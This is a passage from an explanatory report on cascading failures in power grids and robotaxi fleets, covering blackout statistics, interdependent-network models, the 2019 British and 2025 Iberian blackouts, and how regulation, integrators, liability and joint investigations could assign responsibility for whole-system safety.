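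None of these studies measures how many people lose power. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, argue that a large blackout usually comes from one or a few disconnections that leave a big city short of power, rather than from many small losses. In their simulations of the German grid, about 98% of blackouts involved a single disconnection when the lines were moderately loaded, and 90% when heavily loaded. In American data, the sizes of large blackouts follow nearly the same distribution as city sizes.

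This explanation fits the outage data, since dozens of lines can disconnect before any customer notices. It suggests that stronger lines would make very large blackouts only slightly rarer, and that local generation and storage may be a better investment. But the simulations include only overloaded lines, so they provide little evidence about collapses driven by voltage.

### When two networks depend on each other

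A power grid needs a communication network to control it, and the communication network needs electricity. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews a model of this dependence that Buldyrev and colleagues had published earlier that year. Each node in one network has a partner in the other. A node works only while its partner works and while it remains connected to the main part of its own network.

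Suppose the nodes have k links on average, placed at random. A single network keeps a large connected part as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive, but two coupled networks need more than 2.4554/k. With an average of four links per node, a single network can lose up to 75% of its nodes at random, but the coupled pair only 39%. The connected part of a single network shrinks gradually as nodes fail, whereas that of the coupled pair disappears abruptly at the threshold. The coupled networks fail more gradually if enough nodes can work without a partner, for example by using emergency power.

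Buldyrev and colleagues illustrated the model with the blackout in Italy in September 2003. They used maps of the country's power grid and the communication network that controlled it, and assumed that each server drew power from the nearest station. In their example, the loss of one station caused failures that spread back and forth between the two networks until more than half of the system had failed. This shows how the mechanism could work but does not reconstruct the real blackout, which began when lines bringing power from Switzerland disconnected. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) applied a related model to Italy and found that the networks were robust to total failure, although some parts were very vulnerable.

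The main objection is that the model leaves out the physics of power flow and the benefits of communication. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) simulated Poland's 2,383-node grid and gave a varying share of the nodes a link to a communication network. The simulation disabled 5% of the nodes at random and calculated how the power was redistributed. Once a minute, a control centre collected data from the nodes it could reach and reduced load or generation to relieve overloaded lines.

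More links between the grid and its communication network made the grid more robust when the communication nodes had reliable batteries, even if a node's chance of failing rose with the amount of load cut off nearby. Links did harm only when losing a communication node immediately shut down the generators and loads beside it, which Korkali and colleagues consider unrealistic for a well-designed grid. In the simple model of Buldyrev and colleagues, having no links was best.

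*Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (2026), a more recent simulation study, also found limited spread. Cascades between the power and communication networks affected 18 to 25 additional nodes or other elements and stopped within three steps. The size of the initial damage mattered much more than these cascades. The results depend on the backup and alternative routes that the researchers assumed.

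The physical models are more convincing for power grids, but they model overloads and not voltage. They also show why members need a safe response to losing a link, such as the fixed local rules suggested earlier for wind and solar farms. Without that response, the link becomes another path for failures to spread. Korkali and colleagues recommend backup batteries for critical equipment, including traffic signals on important roads. While their charge lasted, such batteries would have removed one cause of the robotaxi stoppage in San Francisco.

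### N−1, reserves and load shedding

Most grid operators follow the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working normally after the loss of any one component. The rule stops cascades that start with a single failure. It gives no assurance when one cause disables several components, or when a second component fails before operators have adjusted to the first failure.

For generation, the rule determines how much reserve an operator needs. Bialek (2019) explains that the British operator held enough for the largest single loss, with no extra margin. On 9 August 2019, this was 1,000 MW. That afternoon, lightning struck a transmission line, and protective equipment cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by the British energy regulator, describes what followed:

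| Event | Generation lost so far |
|---|---|
| The fault disturbs the voltage, and small local generators trip | 150 MW |
| The voltage control at the Hornsea offshore wind farm becomes unstable, and its output drops by 737 MW | 887 MW |
| A steam turbine at Little Barford trips because its speed sensors disagree | 1,131 MW |
| The frequency falls fast enough to trip more small generators | About 1,500 MW |
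| Another 100 MW disappears for unknown reasons, and a gas turbine at Little Barford shuts down | About 1,800 MW |
| More generation disappears at 49 hertz, probably small generators | At least 1,990 MW |

The first three losses occurred within about a second and together exceeded the reserve. Each would have been manageable alone, but all three followed the same lightning strike.

The fourth loss shows how protection settings can use up a reserve. Some older small generators disconnected when the frequency changed by more than 0.125 hertz per second, a setting meant to detect that they had been cut off from the main grid. On the example grid from the first section, a loss of about 600 MW would change the frequency that fast. If 400 MW of generators had this setting, any loss above 600 MW would grow to more than 1,000 MW, so a reserve of 1,000 MW would cover only losses of up to 600 MW.

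When the frequency fell below 48.8 hertz, automatic load shedding disconnected 892 MW of demand, affecting 1.15 million customers. Demand on the transmission grid fell by only 350 MW, because about 550 MW of small generation was apparently lost at the same time, for reasons Ofgem could not explain. The smaller reduction was still enough, and the frequency was back at 50 hertz within five minutes of the lightning strike. Everyone had power again within 45 minutes.

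Load shedding therefore stops cascades driven by a shortage of generation. It can do harm when the problem is high voltage, as it did in Iberia. It also cannot stop a disturbance from reaching other services. In Britain, 29 trains of two related types shut themselves down when the frequency fell below 49 hertz. Drivers could restart some, but 22 needed a technician. Railway companies cancelled 371 services and part of another 220. The electricity cascade stopped within minutes, but the railway took much longer to recover. At some water pumping stations, the backup supply did not start automatically.

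### Islands and microgrids

An operator can also stop a cascade by splitting the grid into islands, each of which must balance its own generation and load. This limits failures that travel along power lines, such as overloads, but does not help against a software fault or an unsuitable relay setting that exists on both sides of the split.

Islands can also form by accident. *SPARC* (2026) describes how, on 4 November 2006, an operator in northern Germany switched off a double line as planned, which overloaded neighbouring lines. Half an hour later, a series of line trips split the continental grid into three islands within 15 seconds. All three kept running, although millions of customers in the western island lost power. But when the Spanish and Portuguese grids separated from the rest of Europe in 2025, they collapsed within seconds.

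An island has less time to restore its balance because it has fewer rotating machines. If the example grid loses 1 GW of generation, its frequency initially falls by about 0.2 hertz per second. In an island with only 4 GW of the same kind of machines, the same loss makes the frequency fall by about 1.6 hertz per second, so it reaches 49 hertz in about 0.6 seconds. Operators can reduce this risk by choosing in advance where to split the grid, but the best place changes during the day. A region with plenty of solar power might have a surplus at noon and a severe shortage after sunset.

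A microgrid is a small island, such as a hospital or campus that can disconnect from the main grid and supply itself. Microgrids do little to stop a cascade on the main grid, but they keep the most important customers supplied. Nesti and colleagues point out that very long blackouts are much rarer than the distribution of blackout sizes might suggest, so planning to survive for a fixed time is realistic. It is still hard to choose how long that should be. In four of the eight grid failures that *SPARC* considers, some customers were without power for more than 12 hours.

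Microgrids can worsen a disturbance if they all disconnect at once. If 500 microgrids were each exporting 2 MW and all disconnected when the voltage dipped, the main grid would lose 1,000 MW, as much as Britain's whole reserve on the day of its August 2019 blackout. Microgrids that were importing power would instead leave the grid with a surplus, as data centres in Virginia did when they disconnected in 2024.

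### Different suppliers and limited fleets

Using a variety of suppliers and settings stops cascades in which many members react identically. Suppose 400 MW of small generators all disconnect when the frequency changes by more than 0.125 hertz per second. A fall of 0.16 hertz per second would trip them all. If their thresholds were spread evenly between 0.125 and 0.5 hertz per second, the same fall would trip only about 37 MW.

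However, none of them would trip if every threshold were above 0.5. When engineers know which setting is safer, everyone should use it. Diversity is more useful against mistakes that nobody has found yet, such as a software fault in one brand of charger. It does not protect against a cause that affects every brand, such as a storm or a sudden drop in price.

Grid operators could extend the N−1 rule by treating all devices that run the same software as one component. With a reserve of 1,000 MW, no software version could then control more than 1,000 MW, or about 143,000 home chargers drawing 7 kW each at once. The manufacturer of a popular charger would have to maintain several independent versions or accept a limit on its sales. Either would cost money, and separately written versions can still share a mistake.

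Limits on fleet behavior reduce the size of the first disturbance. Random delays, for example, spread a surge from chargers over time. For robotaxis, a city could limit how many cars each company may operate in any area that a single power cut could black out. In the earlier remote-help example, a limit of 200 cars would prevent the backlog even if each car needed help every two minutes. But if the mobile network also failed, staff could not help any of the cars, and five companies with 200 cars each could leave 1,000 cars stopped in the same streets.

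### The price of spare capacity

All these defences need capacity that is idle most of the time, such as room for more power on a line or a car that stays at the depot. Dynamic operation saves resources partly by using this capacity. *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (2007) argues that economic pressure also reduces spare capacity in power grids. When blackouts are rare, it is profitable to load the grid more heavily, and when blackouts become frequent, companies upgrade it. In the paper's model, the grid settles near a critical point at which large blackouts are relatively common.

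In the branching model, the critical point is a λ of 1. The measured average of 0.29 is well below that, which counts against a simple version of the theory, although the 0.75 in late stages is closer. The distance from the critical point matters for any decision to save money by using up spare capacity. If doing so raises λ by 0.1, the expected total rises from 1.4 to 1.7 failures when λ starts at 0.3, but from about 7 to 20 when it starts at 0.85, even though the money saved may be the same.

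Margins can also be expensive and protect less than expected. *Long-Term Effect of the n-1 Criterion on Cascading Line Outages* (Ren, Dobson and Carreras, 2008) compared two policies on a simulated 118-node grid with steadily growing load. One enforced the N−1 rule for the ten most serious line failures. The other strengthened lines only after they had failed in a cascade that cut off customers.

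Under the N−1 rule, the grid had fewer small cascades but nearly as many large ones, and it needed about four times as much line capacity for each megawatt it delivered. Many lines were lightly used, while others ran at up to 95% of their limit. Ren and colleagues also note that power flows tend to grow until they use up the capacity an upgrade adds, much as traffic fills a widened road.

The simulation covers only overloads, applies each policy in an idealised form and leaves out new lines, so the factor of four is not a good estimate for a real grid. The simulation does suggest that a margin lasts only if someone stops others from using it up. *For the Grid and Through the Grid* (2010) quotes a related warning from earlier research that some ways of suppressing small blackouts could eventually make large ones more likely.

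Flexible demand and storage could provide spare capacity instead of consuming it. Ofgem lists both storage and customers who briefly change their demand as possible providers of automatic reserve. For example, 100,000 home chargers drawing 7 kW each at night could provide 700 MW by pausing, and a ten-minute pause would hardly inconvenience their owners. They could not provide this reserve at six in the evening, when electricity is expensive and the chargers are idle.

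Batteries create a similar conflict, because a battery that sells all its energy at the evening peak has none left if a power station fails an hour later. Suppose an operator replaces all 1,000 MW of its standby power stations with batteries that are free to trade. It saves money but has no reserve whenever the batteries are empty. If it instead keeps 500 MW of the power stations and pays battery owners to hold back enough energy to supply 700 MW, it has 1,200 MW of reserve and still saves part of the cost of standby. Flexibility therefore adds resilience when an operator pays to keep a fixed part of it unused and checks that this part is available. After the 2019 outage, Ofgem recommended making the checks on reserve providers more transparent.

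### An assurance case for containment

On the example grid, a very small assurance case based on containment might run:

- Claim: no single fault in charging software will cause customers to lose power.
- Argument: no software version controls more than 500 MW of charging, and the grid has 1,000 MW of reserve. If 500 MW of chargers start at once, the frequency falls by about 0.1 hertz per second, which is too slow to trip the small generators set at 0.125.
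- Evidence: a register of the software on every charger, tests of the reserve, and inspections of the small generators' settings.

The case covers any fault that stays within one version, including faults that nobody has imagined, but its limit depends on the state of the grid. On a sunny afternoon, solar plants might replace half of the rotating machines. The same surge would then make the frequency fall by about 0.2 hertz per second and trip the small generators, so the limit would have to be below 300 MW. Two versions that take instructions from the same server would also have to count as one, because a fault in that server could start both groups of chargers.

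The engineers would have to show that each defence works under the conditions in which the grid needs it. They would need to measure the net effect of load shedding, since Britain disconnected 892 MW of demand and gained only 350 MW. To assess how failures spread, they would need figures from storms and peak hours instead of a yearly average. They would also need to check how the defences affect other systems, such as trains that shut down at 49 hertz.

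Averages are particularly poor evidence here. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) studied large events in one local grid and found that events at least twice a given size were still about 40% as common as events at least that size. One bad storm can therefore outweigh years of ordinary records, which makes the average number of outages unreliable. The paper instead uses logarithms of event sizes, which vary much less.

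Power lines have enough small failures to learn from. Dobson estimates that 1,000 cascades, most of them a single stage long, are enough to determine the probability of a long one to within a factor of about 1.5. The utility in that study recorded about 480 cascades a year, so it would need roughly two years of data, provided the grid did not change much during that time. A robotaxi company could not learn from large blackouts in this way because they are too rare. Its safety case would have to rest on a fixed limit, such as the number of cars in each area, and on drills like the one suggested earlier.

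## Who is responsible for the safety of the whole?

Charger makers, the grid operator and the owners of small generators would each hold part of the evidence for the small assurance case for containment. Even if each did its part properly, there might be nobody checking that the combined evidence still supports the case.

In both main cases, companies could defend how their own parts behaved, but that did not show that the whole system was safe. Owners of Spanish solar plants could show that running at a fixed power factor was within the rules, and Waymo could show that one car waiting at a junction where the signals were out was being cautious. Spain at least had a grid operator responsible for how the plants behaved together, but nobody in San Francisco was responsible for how the cars, signals and fire engines worked together.

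Adler and colleagues report that the first and biggest difficulties experts raised in the DynaSoS interviews often came from managerial independence, ahead of any technical obstacle. Some owners had no incentive to serve the common aim, while regulation or a lack of money held others back. Mobility experts thought such problems hindered shared transport more than the difficulty of building safe driverless shuttles did.

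The interviews were about why useful combinations of systems don't get built, so they are only indirect evidence about safety. But the same incentives can discourage safety measures. Suppose a depot could start charging more gradually, at a cost of 2,000 euros a year, and this would lower the yearly chance of a regional power cut by one in 1,000. If the power cut would cost the region 10 million euros and the depot itself 10,000 euros, the measure is worth 10,000 euros a year to the region but only 10 euros a year to the depot.

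The systems engineers in the interviews mostly treated regulation as a fixed constraint. Adler and colleagues prefer to treat it as something engineers can help to adjust, and they mention a "traffic light" scheme from the German energy industry. While a section of the grid is green, companies trade freely. Amber or red means that the section's stability is in danger, and different rules then apply to everyone who trades, stores or generates power there. The scheme regulates the interaction itself, but someone still has to decide when the colour changes.

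### Three layers of decisions

McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021), in *Safer Complex Systems*, offer a framework for finding where responsibility is missing. They developed it for Engineering X, a programme that Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering founded with a safety charity, and drew on accidents in several industries. The framework has three layers:

- **Governance** covers laws, standards and incentives, through which governments express how much risk society will accept.
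- **Management** coordinates design, operation and maintenance, including between companies.
- **Task and technical** covers design and safety analysis, monitoring, and the work of operators and users.

Analysts look in each layer for causes of complexity, such as multiple jurisdictions or the lack of a single owner. They trace the consequences, such as gaps in accountability, and the failures that could result. They then look for controls that would help during design or operation, and for anything that would weaken those controls.

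The framework also separates three ideas that people often confuse. Responsibility is a duty to act, or not to act, to reduce risk. Accountability means having to justify one's decisions, and authority is the power to give orders and enforce them. McDermid and colleagues add that people are morally responsible only if they had control over an action and understood its likely consequences.

In Spain, plant owners controlled the relay settings, but only Red Eléctrica could study the whole grid. San Francisco's emergency managers were responsible for the emergency response but had no authority over the cars in the way. Such splits make it hard to blame any one organisation for the whole failure.

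Two sets of rules can also leave a gap between them. In *Safety, complexity and automated driving* (2021), Burton, McDermid and colleagues examined plans to allow automated lane keeping on British motorways. On some of these roads, a red X above a lane tells drivers to move out of it. The rules for automated lane keeping did not cover such signs or require cars to be able to change lanes. A car could meet these rules and still drive past the X, and human drivers who saw this might react unpredictably.

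Burton and colleagues suggest extending the specification to cover these signs and letting the road's control system direct the cars, so that they all move the same way. They warn that the extra connections could give every car the same security weakness.

The framework is a first version, and McDermid and colleagues do not present it as a validated method. It helps analysts notice a missing duty but does not determine who should take it on. A later summary, Engineering X's *Governance mechanisms and approaches for complex systems definitions*, acknowledges that it can be difficult to assign accountability for a complex system to one person or organisation.

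### What a grid operator can do

Power grids come closest to having someone responsible for the whole. An operator has the duty to keep the grid stable and the authority to instruct power stations. Binding connection codes set out how equipment must behave and can regulate interactions directly. For example, a rule that plants must stay connected up to a certain voltage exists mainly to protect the other plants.

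However, codes can lag behind the equipment. The European connection code for generators dates from 2016 and mostly exempts plants that were already connected. According to Digital Substation, generators below 1 MW are still not required to stay connected through voltage disturbances. Although a single 5 kW rooftop installation hardly matters to the grid, 200,000 of them can supply 1,000 MW.

An operator may also fail to check whether plants comply. Red Eléctrica (2025) said it had planned the day of the blackout as usual, "always assuming that all groups comply" with their obligations. The expert panel later found many protection settings that did not comply. Britain's system operator, NESO, lists compliance testing of generators among its safeguards. Testing can still miss faults, such as the unstable voltage control at the Hornsea wind farm in 2019.

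Penalties after a failure may be too small to make owners check their equipment. The first fines that the Spanish regulator, CNMC, is preparing over the blackout are for minor infringements and are limited to 600,000 euros, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). If checking a plant's relays cost 5,000 euros a year, and an owner who never checked had a one in 200 chance of the maximum fine each year, the expected fine would be 3,000 euros a year and the owner would save money by not checking. More serious cases could bring larger penalties, and El Español reports that CNMC has opened three very serious ones, against the utility Iberdrola, a company called ANAT and the parent company of Red Eléctrica.

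Incentives for the operator can conflict too. Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026) reports that the regulator cut Red Eléctrica's incentive payment for 2025 by 84%, partly because the company used so much gas generation to stabilise the grid. The large utilities blame the company for having too few conventional machines running on the day of the blackout. A regulator has good reason to discourage expensive precautions, but without a clear standard for how much stability is enough, it may also discourage necessary ones.

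Governments can also neglect their part. In October 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings against Spain for lacking an electricity emergency plan that was due by 5 January, according to El Español's *Bruselas expedienta a España por carecer de un plan de preparación* (2026).

### Who controls robotaxis in California

City mobility usually has no equivalent of a grid operator. In California, several public bodies share authority over robotaxis:

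| Body | Main authority |
|---|---|
| Federal road-safety regulator | Vehicle safety standards and recalls |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Permits to test and deploy driverless cars |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Permits to carry passengers commercially |
| Police | Enforcing traffic law |
| City of San Francisco | Streets, signals and emergency services, but no robotaxi permits |

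Smith says local officials are often among the best informed people in this field but the least empowered. He argues that emergency crews effectively subsidise robotaxis when they deal with stranded cars. At the March 2026 hearing, Waymo and the city agreed that the company relied too much on these crews to remove its vehicles. According to SFCTA, officials demanded faster and more reliable communication and compliance with orders to keep cars away from emergency scenes. They could ask Waymo how many remote staff it had for each car but could not require it to answer.

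Since July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has given emergency services more direct ways to deal with driverless cars. Companies must maintain a dedicated telephone line for them and equip each car so that someone standing beside it can talk to a remote employee. Emergency officials can also mark out an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. If a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, a police officer can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company.

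These powers would have been useful in the December blackout, but a company can direct a car to leave within two minutes even if the car cannot move. A car waiting for remote help, or stuck behind one that is, may stay where it is. The law also applies to each company separately. If five companies sent their cars out of an area by the same street, all five could comply and still block the street.

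The DMV's 2026 regulations implement the law and add to it. They require companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. During the blackout, a city employee spent 53 minutes on hold. The DMV can also restrict where, when and how a fleet operates without suspending its whole permit.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and its cars continued to run on city streets. The ban shows that the state can act against a specific danger without ending the service, but it came after the incidents. It may also push some trips onto city streets, and somebody would need to assess the effect on other traffic there.

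Regulators could account for fleet size in permits before anything goes wrong. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, call for extra requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. Cummings also wants federal rules that ensure backup for remote staff. Such requirements would address the queue for remote help more directly than testing one car does. They would not cover several small fleets that together cause the same problem, unless regulators also counted all the cars in an area.

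### Laws for products, operators and interactions

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires someone, typically the manufacturer or developer, to take legal responsibility for how an authorised car drives itself. It also requires a licensed operator for journeys without a responsible person on board. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

The Act's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The second aim concerns the whole road network, but a fleet could meet it on average and still block fire engines during a blackout. The Act's permits for automated passenger services address this risk more directly. Before granting a permit, the authority must consult the emergency services and road authorities likely to be substantially affected. A taxi-like service also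 needs the consent of the local licensing body, which gives British cities more influence than San Francisco has.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity. Its developer must manage risks, test the system and make human oversight possible, and the organisation using it must monitor how it works. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's Parliament and Council agreed to postpone these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Cars mostly fall under separate vehicle legislation.

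The AI Act would have done little about the Iberian cascade, because it excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as the logic in a protective relay. It may also not cover learned software that trades power from batteries, since its purpose is to make money, even if thousands of batteries acting together could destabilise the grid.

International rules focus on the vehicle. A 2022 amendment to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic lets an automated system count as the driver if it meets the relevant technical rules and national law. UN Regulation 157 sets the technical requirements for automated lane keeping, and a later amendment extended it to higher speeds and lane changes. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, which was due for a vote in June 2026, would require manufacturers to have a safety management system and monitor their vehicles in service.

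| Rules | Product | Operator | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| European grid connection code | Yes | Partly | Yes, through required behaviour at the connection |
| California's AB 1777 | Partly | Yes | With emergency services only |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Yes | Yes | Partly, through consultation and local consent |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | No general duty |
| UN Regulation 157 | Yes | No | Limited to how the car behaves in traffic |

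None of these laws requires an assurance case that covers a fleet, a grid and a city's signals together. The grid code comes closest to regulating interaction because grid operators study the whole network and can use the results to set requirements for each plant.

### A designated integrator

A city could have a body with a similar role. In *An Analysis of Systems-of-Systems Opportunities and Challenges Related to Mobility*, Axelsson and Nylander report on a Swedish study with vehicle makers and the national transport administration. They conclude that urban mobility often needs a central coordinator to share data and balance incentives, and they expect that the city administration will often have to look after the public interest.

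Such an integrator would maintain the safety argument for the whole system and would need the authority to demand changes from the members. The cost need not be prohibitive. With 30 staff at $200,000 each, it would cost $6 million a year, or $7.50 per resident in a city of 800,000. The companies would also have to pay for any changes to their products, which could be harder for a small newcomer than for Waymo.

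A more serious objection is that an integrator would concentrate control. If one control room could direct every robotaxi and charger in a city, a mistake or a successful attack there could affect all of them. An integrator may also have its own interests to defend, as Red Eléctrica does in the dispute over the blackout. Both problems would be smaller if the integrator only set limits for a few named hazards, such as blocked emergency routes or a sudden rise in load, and left each company to decide how to stay within them. A separate regulator would have to oversee the integrator.

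### Sharing data and settings

An integrator needs information that companies may regard as trade secrets. For that reason, Waymo at first withheld even the number of stops during the San Francisco blackout. Some secrecy is reasonable, because competitors could learn from a company's software or staffing. But the earlier formula for the remote-help queue needs only three figures, which a company could give a regulator in confidence without revealing how its cars recognise a dark signal.

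For a grid, the equivalent would be a register of relay settings, including which side of a transformer each relay measures. ENTSO-E (2026) recommends closer coordination and data exchange among everyone involved in the power system. Access to the register would have to be limited, because an attacker could use a complete one to find the voltage that would disconnect the most plants. Inspectors would also need to check the entries against the equipment, since wrong entries could give false confidence.

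### Testing the response together

Joint exercises can reveal faults that a review of documents would miss. CNMC called the recovery "swift and effective" in its review of how Spain restored power, but some power stations in the contingency plans were unavailable, so operators had to use others. Only some stations can start without power from the grid, and they have to supply the rest in sequence. According to González, the regulator now wants Red Eléctrica to stop planned outages at such stations from coinciding.

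To practise recovering from a national blackout without causing one, operators can start one station without outside power and use it to energise an isolated part of the network. Digital Substation considers it critical to require such tests every three years or after significant changes to voltage regulators or protection. In the San Francisco area, two county transport authorities plan to use a federal grant to develop emergency protocols, and the supervisors at the hearing asked Waymo and city agencies to join them. The partners would also need to rehearse the protocols with realistic numbers of calls and stopped cars to find out whether Waymo could answer the telephone during a blackout.

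### Who pays for a shared failure

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm, but it works poorly when many of them contribute to one failure. Suppose a grid can survive a loss of up to 1,500 MW, and ten plants of 200 MW each disconnect because of wrong settings. The grid loses 2,000 MW and fails. If any one plant had stayed connected, the grid would still have lost 1,800 MW and failed, so each owner can truthfully argue that its mistake made no difference.

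Courts or legislators can divide the damages among all ten owners. Regulators can also penalise a wrong setting whenever an inspector finds one, whether or not it caused a blackout. Such violations are easier to prove, and penalising them encourages owners to correct mistakes early. The penalties would not apply to companies whose correct but unhelpful behaviour contributed to the failure.

Insurance can at least get money to victims quickly. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer of an automated car compensates people injured in an accident the car causes while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever else is liable. This approach works less well for a delayed ambulance than for a crash, because it may be impossible to show that the patient would have recovered with faster treatment.

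Insurers could also demand evidence about fleet-wide failures before offering cover. But losses from a shared cause are difficult to insure. If 1,000 sites each have an independent 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in a year, an insurer can expect to pay about $1 million a year. If a single software fault causes all the losses, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $100 million in about one year out of a hundred. It would have to hold large reserves for that year, and might prefer to exclude such faults from the policy.

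### Investigating the whole incident

European law required an investigation of the Iberian blackout because it was so severe. ENTSO-E set up a panel to investigate two weeks after the blackout, and the panel met 16 times before publishing its final report almost 11 months after the event. Its task was to find root causes and recommend improvements, and ENTSO-E stresses that the report does not assign liability. Leaving liability out can make companies more willing to share what they know, although the panel still struggled to get complete data.

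Smaller incidents can be investigated in a similar way. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes a 17-member panel, again chaired by someone from a grid company that the incident had not affected. The panel traced the incident to a broken wire, followed a couple of minutes later by an unexpected drop in generation that overloaded other lines. Frequent investigations of smaller incidents give engineers more evidence than they would get by waiting for a national blackout.

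No comparable panel had a duty to investigate the San Francisco stoppage. State regulators looked into it and the city held a hearing, but no public account yet combines Waymo's request logs with the city's emergency calls and the state of each traffic signal. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, without assigning blame. To investigate a failure like San Francisco's, they would also need records from the electricity company, the city and the mobile networks.
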